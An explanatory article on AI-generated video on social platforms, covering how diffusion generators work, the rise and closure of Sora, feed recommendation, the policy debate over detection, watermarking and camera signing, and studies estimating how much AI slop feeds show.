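# AI-generated and altered video on online platforms, and how hard it is to detect

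## How AI video is made and how it reaches viewers

AI-generated video is video made by a generative model instead of a camera. A video generator takes a written prompt, a still picture or another video and returns a clip a few seconds long, now usually with matching speech and sound. The public has had such tools since 2023. By 2025 their output was realistic enough to pass for a recording and cheap enough for one person to post dozens of clips a day, and TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook now carry many of them among ordinary videos. Many are jokes or advertisements. Others are AI slop, which is low-effort material made in bulk, usually to earn views or money, and some imitate news or phone footage of events that never happened. Platforms, lawmakers and researchers disagree about how serious this is and what would help, and much of that argument depends on how generators work and how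 apps choose which video to show next.

### From a prompt to a clip

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually remove it until a picture is left. OpenAI's Sora, for a time the best-known generator, worked this way.

Raw video contains too much data for a generator to process directly. Five seconds at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 24 frames a second is 120 frames, or about 332 million numbers, since each pixel needs three for its colour. So an encoder network first learns to compress video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder network learns to rebuild the frames from that grid with little visible loss. In a design common among openly published generators, each cell of the grid holds 16 numbers and represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames, which reduces the 332 million numbers to about 7 million. The generator works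 entirely on this compressed version, called the latent representation.

To train the generator, developers take real captioned videos, compress them, and mix in a known amount of noise. In one widely used recipe, if z is the compressed video, ε is pure noise and t is the share of noise between 0 and 1, the mixture is

x = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

The network receives x, t and the caption, and must estimate ε − z, the direction from the clean video towards the noise. The developers measure the error, adjust the network slightly to reduce it, and repeat this with a vast number of examples.

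To make a new clip, the software runs the process backwards. It starts with a grid of pure noise, then repeatedly computes the network's estimate and takes a small step in the opposite direction, typically tens of times. The early steps settle the layout and movement, and the later ones settle the texture of skin or cloth. The prompt guides every step. Commonly, the software computes the estimate both with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. The decoder then turns the finished grid into frames. The software does not look up existing footage and splice it together, so there is usually no original for a doubtful viewer to find.

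In image-to-video generation, the user supplies a still picture. The encoder compresses it, the software keeps it fixed as the opening frame, and the model generates the later frames by removing noise. If the picture is a real photograph, the clip opens on a real face or street, but everything after that is made up.

Clips are short mainly because longer ones need far more computing power and memory. The network compares each piece of the grid with every other piece, which is how a woman's coat keeps its colour from the first frame to the last. In the design above, five seconds of 720p video make about 108,000 pieces and nearly 12 billion pairs. Fifteen seconds make three times as many pieces and nine times as many pairs. Engineers have shortcuts, but the increase is still steep. Users can get around the limit by having the generator continue from the end of a finished clip, but small errors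 then build up and faces or objects slowly change.

Google's current generator, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes clips of three to 15 seconds, up from a maximum of 10 in the previous version (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Extensions take a clip to 30 seconds. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, makes 30 seconds in one pass and reaches two minutes by extension (杨, 2026, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*). Longer AI videos are mostly separate clips cut together. The cuts do little to reveal that a video is AI-generated, because ordinary online videos also change shot every few seconds.

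### Four things that people call AI video

In fully generated video, AI creates every frame. Altered footage starts as a real recording, and AI changes part of it, for example by swapping a face, changing lip movements or adding an object. Because most of what the viewer sees in altered footage was filmed, it is hard to detect with software that looks for signs of generation, and it doesn't fit labels that offer only "real" or "AI".

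Video generators also produce obvious animation, which nobody mistakes for a recording. In March 2026, a TikTok account with a parody of the dating show *Love Island*, played by talking fruit, became one of the fastest-growing accounts in the United States. People argued about whether such clips should earn money, and hardly discussed deception.

Other videos combine an AI-written script or an AI voice with ordinary pictures, such as stock footage, photographs, slides or screen recordings. General-purpose AI models have made these much easier to produce. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) described an experiment in which the video maker Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. The model researched the subject, wrote the script, narrated it in a cloned voice, added a digital presenter and edited the video. The same article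 mentions a promotional film that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assembled for about $2 by writing code that drew the animation. Software that checks pictures for traces of a video generator would find none in that film, though hardly any of the work was human.

A single video can combine all of these, for example a cloned voice over two generated shots and a minute of archive film. Any figure for the share of videos that are "AI" therefore depends heavily on which kinds it includes. Any of the four kinds can be slop, though plenty of AI video is not.

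### From the spaghetti clip to the generators of December 2026

On 27 March 2023 a Reddit user posted a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, made with a text-to-video tool called ModelScope. The clip was silent, Smith's features melted and re-formed, and the pasta moved unnaturally. People have since given the same prompt to each new generator as an informal test, so the results are a useful but unscientific record of progress.

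OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, and opened it to paying subscribers in the United States and Canada that December. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, was tried on an informal test of video generators, a clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti. It produced a convincing likeness with matching audio, though viewers complained that the spaghetti crunched. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which it said generated speech and sound effects that matched the picture (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). By February 2026 at least one reviewer thought Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's founding company ByteDance, had passed the spaghetti test outright.

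Rankings of video generators change quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people two clips without naming the generators, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a score like those used to rank chess players. Runway (2025), an American video company, reported on 1 December 2025 that its Gen-4.5 ranked first with 1,247 points. When OpenAI announced Sora's closure less than four months later, the best version of Sora 2 had fallen to 19th, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

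By November 2026, sound had become standard in AI video, clips ran to 15–30 seconds, and one of the three best-rated generators had open weights, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it on their own machines, so no company can refuse a prompt, insist on a watermark or withdraw the model. Kling 4.0, a commercial product, launched on 15 October 2026 with stereo sound and lip movements that match speech in several languages. *Kling AI drops version 4.0* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes it as competitive with two other Chinese generators, Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5, but not clearly better. Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November at a price 30% below its predecessor's, according to the company's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

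That price works out at about 7 US cents for each second of 720p video, or $1.04 for a 15-second clip, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), by the software directory TrustList, which worked from Google's price list. The lowest resolution costs 2.3 cents a second and 4K about 21 cents. Chinese companies have charged less. Vidu Q4 Preview, which Shengshu released on 8 October 2026, started at 0.09 yuan a second, a little over one US cent, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. These prices are per attempt, so a maker who throws away three clips for each one kept pays four times as much per clip kept. However, Oberoi noted that Google's video editor, Google Vids, offers 15-second generation at no extra cost.

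### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 with its own app, which had a TikTok-like feed of AI clips and let users insert themselves and their friends into scenes. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on 26 April, and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, was due to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

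In a statement printed in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) relayed that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, put the running cost at around $1 million a day while the number of users dropped from about one million to 500,000. It also reported worry inside the company that low-quality engagement clips would hurt the OpenAI brand, and competitive pressure from Anthropic to use scarce computing power for coding and business products. Together, these accounts suggest that too few people kept using Sora to justify the expense of making video. A licensing deal under which Disney was to invest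 $1 billion also ended before any money had changed hands.

None of this suggests that demand for AI video in general has fallen, since rivals kept releasing generators throughout the year. Sora itself may return in another form. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks to pass it to a start-up that would sell tools to film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the trained model, according to a summary of the report by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. Sora clips remain in circulation, and Sora 2 features heavily in tests from late 2025 and early 2026, so some of the evidence about AI video concerns a generator that is no longer on sale.

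### How a feed chooses videos for someone who follows nobody

Older social networks mostly showed people posts from friends and accounts they followed. TikTok's For You page, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels rely far more on recommendation. One video fills the screen, a swipe brings the next, and even a viewer who has never followed anyone gets an endless supply.

The platforms keep the details private, but the general method is well known. A fast, rough filter cuts a stock of many millions of videos to perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, going by language, country, current popularity and likeness to clips the viewer has already watched. A slower model then predicts what this particular viewer would do with each candidate, and the system adds the predictions up. In simplified form:

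score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment) + (expected seconds watched × value of a second)

The platform sets the values. Other terms cover shares, replays and complaints, and separate rules keep the feed from showing the same subject or account too often.

A new viewer has no history, so the app starts with popular clips on varied subjects, sometimes after asking about their interests. It learns their tastes quickly because they don't have to press anything. Finishing a clip, replaying it and swiping away after one second all indicate what they like, and a few minutes of scrolling provide dozens of these signals.

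A recommendation system has no viewing data on a new video, so it first shows the video to a small group of viewers. If enough of them keep watching, it shows the video to a larger group, and so on. TikTok has said since 2020 that an account's follower count is not a direct factor in its recommendations, though followers help by giving a video its early views. A day-old account can therefore reach a million people with one video.

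This suits anyone who posts in bulk, since every upload gets its own trial and the poster usually loses little when one fails. If each upload has probability p of taking off, the chance that at least one of n uploads does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If, for illustration, one upload in 200 takes off, someone who films and edits one video a week has a 23% chance of a success in a year, while someone who posts ten generated clips a day has a 78% chance within a month. Those 300 clips, at 15 seconds each, would cost about $313 at Google's 720p price and under $60 at Vidu's lowest. When a clip takes off, the poster can make twenty variations of it by that evening.

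This calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of bulk posting. Platforms have rules against repetitive uploads, each of ten hurried clips may have a worse chance than one careful video, and viewers who dislike AI video swipe it away, which lowers its score. But the score measures attention, so a false 15-second clip scores as well as a true one if viewers watch both to the end.

Viewers see a clip with very little context. They did not choose the account that posted it and have probably never seen its name, and the next video is one swipe away. Other accounts download successful clips and repost them, often on a different app, and the copies may lack the caption or comments that showed the original was made with AI.

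## The main views on AI video and where they part

Most people in this debate want something done about AI video short of a total ban, and they disagree mainly about where to intervene. One camp trusts platforms' software to find AI video, another wants AI video generators to mark their output, and a third wants cameras to certify real footage. Others think a video's content matters more than the tool used to make it, and their main opponents want platforms to stop promoting and paying for AI video. Many people hold more than one of these views. For example, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, favours automatic detection and also argues that AI video can be as good as any other.

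### Let software find it

From 2024 YouTube relied mainly on uploaders to disclose AI use. Since May 2026 it has also labelled videos when its systems detect significant use of realistic AI that the uploader has not disclosed. YouTube announced the change in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) as a way to make labelling more reliable. This makes sense because people who want to pass off a generated clip as real are the least likely to disclose it.

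The case also rests on scale. YouTube said in 2025 that people uploaded more than 20 million videos a day on average, far more than any staff could watch. In *'The Interview': What Is YouTube's Dominance Doing to Us?* (The Daily, *New York Times*, 28 March 2026), Mohan said that AI lets people make low-quality videos in huge numbers but can also help the company fight them. He pointed out that YouTube had dealt with spam and clickbait before.

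Researchers who build detectors also prefer them because they don't need anyone's cooperation. In *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Paul Friedl accepts that detection software is currently unreliable and inferior to marks. He still thinks it can be the only remedy against malicious actors, who can strip the marks or choose a generator that never adds any.

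Sceptics expect detectors to fall behind the tools used to evade them. Mel Morris, who runs the AI research company Corpora.ai, said in Birchall's *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop* (2026) that people would respond to any working detector by building AI tools to fool it. He was speaking mostly about text, but makers of video generators can also use a detector's results to improve their output.

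False positives worry Mohan too. If, for illustration, a detector wrongly flagged one real video in 100, and nearly all of YouTube's 20 million daily uploads were real, it would mislabel about 200,000 videos a day. To limit the damage, YouTube lets uploaders correct labels they think are wrong, and a label alone affects neither recommendations nor earnings. But dishonest uploaders can also remove correct labels. YouTube makes a label permanent only in a few cases, such as when the video came from its own AI tools or carries Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, stating that AI generated all of it. YouTube therefore trusts a mark from the generator more than its own detector. It has not explained how that detector works, as The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) noted, so outsiders have little basis for judging how far to trust it.

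### Mark it where it is made

The company that runs a generator knows that a clip is AI-generated and can easily record this when it makes the file, whereas anyone who sees the clip later has to guess. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard for Content Credentials, a record attached to the file. Companies can also add a watermark to the picture or sound itself, which does not depend on anyone keeping the attached record.

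Lawmakers in Europe and California have adopted this approach. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make their generators' output detectable by machine, and a code of practice completed on 10 June 2026 asks for at least two kinds of mark on each file. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that Josh Becker, a California state senator, worked with EU lawmakers on the rules, and that the first of them took effect in both places at the start of August.

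California's law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment of 30 September 2026 removed that threshold, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in the state. This closes an obvious gap, since deceivers could have used the exempt small generators, but it does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

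Some supporters of marking think the technology is ready and the platforms are holding it back. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata, reported on tests in which the online publication Indicator posted AI images and videos to several platforms. Some platforms recognised one company's marks and missed another's. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt the C2PA standard tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC also wants generators to record each file's origin in both common formats, so that a platform that reads only one can still find it.

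Quinn's argument is persuasive when platforms ignore existing marks, but it does not help when a clip's maker has removed the mark. Friedl's criticism of the European code concentrates on that case. Under the code, companies are to give the public free tools for checking marks. Honest viewers need these tools, but deceivers can use them to test whether they have erased a mark. Friedl also objects that the AI Act places one technical duty on the companies that make generators, although fraud, political disinformation and spam are different problems that also involve platforms and public authorities. He would prefer a permanent forum, led by regulators, where all these parties have to work together and can change the rules as the technology changes.

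### Prove what is real

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote at the end of 2025 that the major platforms would do good work identifying AI content but would get worse at it as AI improved at imitating reality. He concluded that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". In the post, which Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes at length, he suggested that camera makers could sign each image cryptographically at capture. In 2023 Leica released a camera that signs its photographs, and Sony has since offered signing for video.

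Signing genuine footage suits people's incentives better than marking AI video. Someone who posts a deceptive AI clip wants to remove its mark, which is usually easier than forging one, while a journalist with genuine footage will take care to preserve its signature. To pass off a fake as signed footage, a deceiver would have to forge a signature or trick a camera into signing something false.

Signed footage would also help when people dismiss genuine video as AI, a problem that labels on AI video cannot solve. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, a genuine video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and the Department of Homeland Security, and many commenters insisted that it was AI. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* uses the case to argue for labelling what is real. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage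 a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. A missing AI label does little to refute such a dismissal, because AI videos often go unlabelled, whereas a valid signature from a camera would be positive evidence that the footage is real.

The plan depends on many companies, which Poynter says include camera and phone makers, social media platforms, and the makers of browsers and operating systems. Engadget complained that Mosseri gave few details of how the plan would work at the necessary scale, and that he was leaving others to tell Instagram's three billion users what is real. During the transition, while most genuine videos are still unsigned, viewers can infer nothing from a missing signature. If they later learn to distrust unsigned video, they will doubt a witness who filmed an event on an old phone or removed the record to stay anonymous.

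Mosseri also suggested that creators could show they were real by posting raw, unflattering images. This seems unlikely to work for long, since generators can imitate bad lighting and shaky camerawork.

### Judge the video, not the tool

Mohan objects to sorting videos by the tool used to make them, and he draws on YouTube's own history. In his annual letter, YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), he recalled that watching other people play video games once seemed odd and is now mainstream entertainment, and he concluded that YouTube should not impose preconceived notions on its creators. He also compared AI with the synthesizer, Photoshop and computer-generated imagery, which were all new tools that became ordinary. Bloomberg covered the letter on 21 January in *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

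Mohan had put the point more sharply to *Wired* in 2025, as quoted in Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. He said that a video is no better or worse for being 75% AI-generated rather than 5%, and that "what's important is that it was done by a human being". In the March 2026 interview he warned that too many false positives would kill a new form of creativity. He also promised not to let AI slop overrun YouTube, and his letter proposed to reduce it by building on the systems that already limit spam, clickbait and repetitive videos. So Mohan accepts that slop is a problem but wants YouTube to identify it by its quality.

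YouTube has a commercial interest in this position. Its owner, Google, sells a video generator, and Mohan reported in his letter that more than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, and people outside the company also make it. Morris, for example, thinks businesses should ask whether information is accurate and stop assuming that anything AI-generated is worthless. The argument is weakest on Mohan's condition that a human made the video. That condition was easy to apply when AI supplied a few shots, but it is hard to say whether Nate Herk's single instruction to GPT-6 Astra would meet it.

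Misinformation researchers Felix Simon of the University of Oxford, Sacha Altay of the University of Zurich and Hugo Mercier of the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris also argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They granted that AI could increase the supply of false stories but doubted that people would consume many more of them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises some of their other reasons. Better picture quality may not help a producer of misinformation, because a polished clip can look less authentic. Messages tailored to each recipient have limited persuasive effect, because most people pay them little attention.

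Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluding that the large effects people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. If they are right, a crash programme against AI video would target a minor cause of a long-standing problem.

Simon and Altay's conclusion covers elections, not fraud or children's viewing. The year they studied came before Veo 3 and Sora 2. The point about demand is also weaker for feeds, where people see videos they never looked for. Simon and Altay could reply that people can see a clip without believing it or changing their vote.

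### Stop recommending it and paying for it

Children's advocates have the most detailed demands. On 1 April 2026 the American non-profit Fairplay sent a letter to Mohan and to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In all, 135 organisations and 102 experts signed it, among them the American Federation of Teachers, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky. As Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026) sets out, they want YouTube to:

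- label all AI-generated content clearly;
- bar it from the YouTube Kids app;
- prohibit it in videos on the main site that are made for children;
- stop recommending it to anyone under 18;
- give parents a switch, off by default, that controls AI content even in a child's searches;
- stop all investment in AI videos for children. (Google had just put $1 million into Animaj, an AI studio that makes them.)

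The signers argue that slop distorts children's sense of reality, overwhelms their learning and captures their attention. They also place the burden of proof on YouTube, saying it must act now if there is no evidence that such videos are safe. Simon and Altay, by contrast, look for evidence of harm before recommending alarm. Labels do not help toddlers, who cannot read them. YouTube's prominent label also covers only realistic video, while the notice for an AI cartoon appears in the expanded description.

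YouTube spokesperson Boot Bullwinkle replied that YouTube Kids limits AI-generated videos to a small group of vetted, high-quality channels and that parents can block individual channels, according to VietNamNet's *Experts urge YouTube to crack down on AI junk targeting children*. Fairplay wants YouTube to go further by banning AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids and restricting them on the main site for everyone under 18.

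Adult creators complain mainly about competition. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, says that slop producers make it hard for talented creators to get their videos seen. On 24 August 2026, YouTube began counting a public view of a long video as soon as it starts to play, rather than after roughly 10 to 30 seconds of watching. Mendez (2026) reported in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* that creators feared the change would bring much more slop.

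Tom May, in Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, thinks that YouTube's business model explains its reluctance to do more about AI slop. Subscription music services pay artists from a shared pool, so every AI track that earns royalties takes money from musicians. Spotify has said it will stop recommending AI artists, and TIDAL has cut off royalties for AI tracks. YouTube earns most of its money from advertising, and May argues that any video people watch gives it another place to sell an advertisement. Kapwing points out that advertisers may object to appearing beside slop, which would weaken this incentive.

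YouTube has moved some way towards its critics' position. In July 2026 it listed three kinds of video that cannot earn money, which May describes as generic and repetitive content, off-putting or emotionally manipulative content, and AI personas. On 5 December Kotzer (2026) reported a plan to stop paying for AI music as well, in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*. But YouTube still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules, as McClure (2026) noted in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. In November 2026, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) could offer viewers only partial ways to avoid these videos, such as cutting down on Shorts.

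Stricter enforcement also hurts some human creators. By June 2026 YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them. Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that people who make their own videos but never show their faces said the crackdown was penalising them too. Creators also disagree about using AI. In August, Cobb (2026) reported in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many had begun to reconsider their own use after the popular YouTuber Hank Green made headlines for using it. A rule against paying for any AI-assisted video would deny payment to some of the creators who are asking for protection.

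### Which of these can go together

Detection and marking complement each other. Marks can identify video from companies that cooperate, detectors can look for the rest, and YouTube already uses both. Signing real footage is also compatible with marking AI video, because Content Credentials can record either origin. California's law covers makers of both recording devices and AI generators. Mosseri and YouTube therefore disagree mostly about which approach will still work in a few years.

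Refusing to recommend or pay for AI video is harder to combine with the other positions. A platform can exclude only what it can identify, so this policy depends on detection or marking. It also needs them to be more accurate than labelling does, because a wrong decision about pay can cost someone a month's income, while a wrong label is an annoyance the uploader can correct. YouTube promises that a label alone won't affect recommendations or pay, which protects creators from the detector's mistakes but does very little to meet Fairplay's demands.

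Mohan and Fairplay could both support removing bulk uploads that nobody checked. They would still disagree about a careful, well-made AI cartoon for four-year-olds, which Mohan would judge like any other cartoon and Fairplay would keep off YouTube Kids. More data may not settle that dispute, since it is partly about who should have to prove what. Several other disagreements do depend on facts:

- How much AI video do feeds show people, and how much of it is slop? The complaint that slop crowds out human creators needs the amount to be large. Simon and Altay's position could survive a large amount, provided that it has little effect on what people believe.
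- Can software recognise AI-generated video, including clips from generators it has never encountered and real footage that AI has altered in part, without accusing people who filmed something real? YouTube is betting that it can, and Mosseri expects it to get worse at the task.
- Do marks survive compression, reposting and deliberate removal, and do platforms read them and tell viewers? Quinn's view is that platforms could do their part now if they chose to. Friedl doubts that marks will stop people who are determined to deceive.
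- Can viewers tell AI video from real footage, and do labels change what they believe? If viewers ignore labels, better detection and marking will achieve much less. Maurice Jakesch of Bauhaus University in Weimar has also warned, in remarks that IPTC relays, that patchy labelling could affect trust in unexpected ways.
- Whom has AI video harmed, and how badly? The case for urgent action is much stronger if fraud, false news and damage to children are common than if the main result is a more tiresome feed.

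## How much of what people watch is AI-made, and who earns from it

Nobody outside the platforms knows what share of the videos people watch is AI-generated. Researchers have counted AI videos in the feeds of new accounts, on hashtag pages and in search results, and their figures run from under 2% to nearly 60%. Much of that spread is because they counted different things at different dates.

### Uploads, recommendations, views and labels

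News stories often confuse four measures of AI-generated video. The share of uploads is the fraction of newly posted videos that are AI-generated. The share of recommendations is the fraction of videos an app shows a particular viewer that are AI-generated, so it differs from person to person. The share of views is the fraction of all video views that go to AI-generated videos. The share of labelled posts is the fraction of posts that carry the platform's AI label.

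Uploads and views can be far apart because most videos find almost no audience. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, reported that a YouTube video with only 150 views has already beaten about two-thirds of all the videos on the site. If u is the AI share of uploads, and r is the average number of views for an AI video divided by the average for other videos, then

share of views = (u × r) ÷ (u × r + 1 − u)

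Suppose that 30% of uploads are AI-generated. If those videos average a fifth as many views as the rest, they account for 8% of views. If they average twice as many, they account for 46%.

Labels undercount AI video because many people who post it do not disclose it. If half the AI uploads in this example carried a label, labelled videos would be 15% of uploads. TikTok announced in November 2025 that it had labelled 1.3 billion videos, so that figure does not show how much AI video is on the app. Academic researchers estimated earlier that year that users made about 117 million TikTok posts in a day, and at that rate 1.3 billion is about 11 days of uploads.

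### What a new account is shown

The most quoted figures come from two tests by Kapwing, a video-editing company. In October 2025 Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts. It counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%), though the first 16 Shorts included no slop. It also classed 165 videos (33%) as "brainrot", compulsive and nonsensical clips that are often but not always made with AI.

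Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 and published the result in June in *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Of the first 500 videos, 294 (59%) were slop, including the first one. One of the report's subheadings instead says "one in three".

Each set of 500 videos came from one account, and the videos in a feed are not independent of one another, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four percentage points, does not apply. TikTok adjusts a new account's feed to its location and language, so a test in another country might have found a different mix, as might one in another week. The tester's behaviour may also have affected the results, since pausing over a clip to decide whether it is AI-generated can lead the app to show more like it. Kapwing did not report how long its tester spent on each video and did not repeat either test with other accounts. Southern (2026),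 in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, also pointed out that the 59% figure comes from a single account.

The comparison between the platforms is weaker still. The tests were seven months apart, and OpenAI had released Sora 2 only weeks before the first. Kapwing also defined slop broadly on TikTok, counting any video with obviously AI-generated pictures, plus low-quality compilations of clips with clearly AI-written scripts and AI voices. This definition includes careful AI animations but misses clips realistic enough to fool the tester. So the 59% is better read as the share of videos that looked or sounded AI-made to one reviewer. It could overstate the amount of slop while missing some AI-made videos.

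The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* noted that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-created content. Kapwing also sells an AI video generator, which it promotes at the end of its *55 AI-Generated Video Statistics*. It is hard to say which way these interests would push the count, though a startling number is good publicity for either product.

Kapwing found that about a fifth of the Shorts shown to one new account in October 2025 were AI-generated. It did not test longer videos, established users' feeds or the site's full stock of videos, most of which hardly anyone watches. Some press coverage overstated this result. One article was headlined *Over 20% of YouTube is now “AI slop” and they’re making millions*. The Decoder's headline, *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, was more accurate, but it still generalised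 from one new user to all of them. Kapwing added to the confusion by writing that slop or brainrot might make up 21–33% of "YouTube's feed", although feeds differ between users.

### Hashtag pages and search results

For its TikTok report Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos by hand. It chose 20 popular categories, took at least three popular hashtags for each, and counted the slop among the videos featured on each hashtag's page. The results varied enormously:

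| Category | Share that Kapwing classed as AI slop, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

These differences make sense because fitness and fashion videos usually sell a particular person's body, clothes or skill, whereas history videos need pictures of things nobody can film, and cartoons don't need filming. The range is probably the report's most useful finding, because two people with different tastes could see very different amounts of AI video in the same app.

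The category figures depend heavily on the choice of hashtags. Of 100 videos under #cartoonkids, 97 were slop, but under #babytok, where parents post about their babies, about one in ten were. Kapwing could have raised or lowered the 57.4% considerably by checking more videos under one hashtag and fewer under the other. It also wrongly described the figure as the share of all TikTok videos aimed at children. TikTok decides which videos to feature on a hashtag page, so the sample covers neither everything uploaded nor everything children watch.

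For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues at AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They used searches rather than feeds because a feed depends so much on what its owner has already watched. They searched for 13 hashtags on subjects such as Donald Trump, the Pope, health and history, and examined the top 30 results for each search. Two people judged every post from the pictures alone, without captions or labels, and then discussed the cases on which they differed. After a trial round, they disagreed on only about 4% of posts.

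On TikTok, AI images appeared in 183 of 720 results (25%) on 16 June and 161 of 690 (23%) on 26 June. These counts include still pictures as well as video, but leave out posts in which only the voice was AI. About a third of the AI posts in the first batch mixed AI images with ordinary ones. The AI share ranged from 18% in Poland to 40% in Germany for #history and its translations, and from 3% to 17% for health. On Instagram, AI images appeared in 19 of 690 results, which is under 3%, although the study's text gives 4.9%. The researchers suggested that Instagram's share might have been higher if they had looked only at its short videos.

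Evidence about views is rare, but in the study's first TikTok batch, four of the 30 most-viewed videos (13%) were AI slop, about half the AI share of the search results as a whole. The most-viewed of the four had 64 million views. Users also shared AI posts about 1.15 times as often as other posts.

Other searches have produced similar or much lower figures. In *1 in 5 top tiktok videos in life impacting industries*, the marketing agency Hallam found that one in five top TikTok videos for 25 searches, such as "doctor advice" and "saving money", involved AI. This count included AI-assisted videos as well as fully generated ones.

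Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) found the lowest overall figure, 5.3%, in *AI-Generated “Slop” in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*. They searched YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 for ten topics that first-year medical students find difficult, such as the urea cycle. One researcher watched at least 30 seconds of each of the 1,082 relevant videos (or the whole video, if it was shorter) and flagged those with signs of AI. Three reviewers then watched the flagged videos in full and judged 57 to be slop. The rate was 5.8% on YouTube and 3.7% on TikTok.

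That is far below Kapwing's 35% for science and education. The researchers searched more than a year earlier, before Veo 3, for topics that casual viewers seldom look up, and they said they had probably missed better-made AI videos. Format also made a large difference. The reviewers judged 37 of the 279 Shorts to be slop (about 13%), compared with 10 of the 535 longer videos (under 2%). A study that covers only short video will find a higher share of AI than one that covers all of YouTube.

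The slop in this sample was not especially popular. On YouTube it attracted roughly a tenth as much engagement as the average video, although views varied so widely that the gap could be due to chance. Slop made up 5.8% of the YouTube search results, but if that ratio is real and applies to views, it received only about 0.6% of their views.

### Random samples

Counting AI uploads requires a random sample, and neither YouTube nor TikTok gives researchers a dependable way to draw one. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sample YouTube by guessing the 11-character identifier that every video has. If an identifier contains a hyphen, YouTube's search engine can find the video from only the characters before the hyphen. Random guesses therefore succeed far more often, and the researchers can build a sample in a few hours.

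The researchers need months to sample TikTok. Each video's identifier is a 19-digit number, and the first half of its binary form encodes the second at which the user posted the video. The researchers choose a random second since TikTok began, try tens of thousands of possible values for the other half, and keep any videos they find. They repeat this until the sample is large enough to describe the whole app.

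These samples let researchers estimate how many videos a platform holds, which they need to work out what share is AI-made. If a search turns up 5,000 AI videos, that could be a large or a tiny share, depending on the total. The samples include each video's length, date and number of views, but not whether AI made the pictures, so somebody still has to judge each video.

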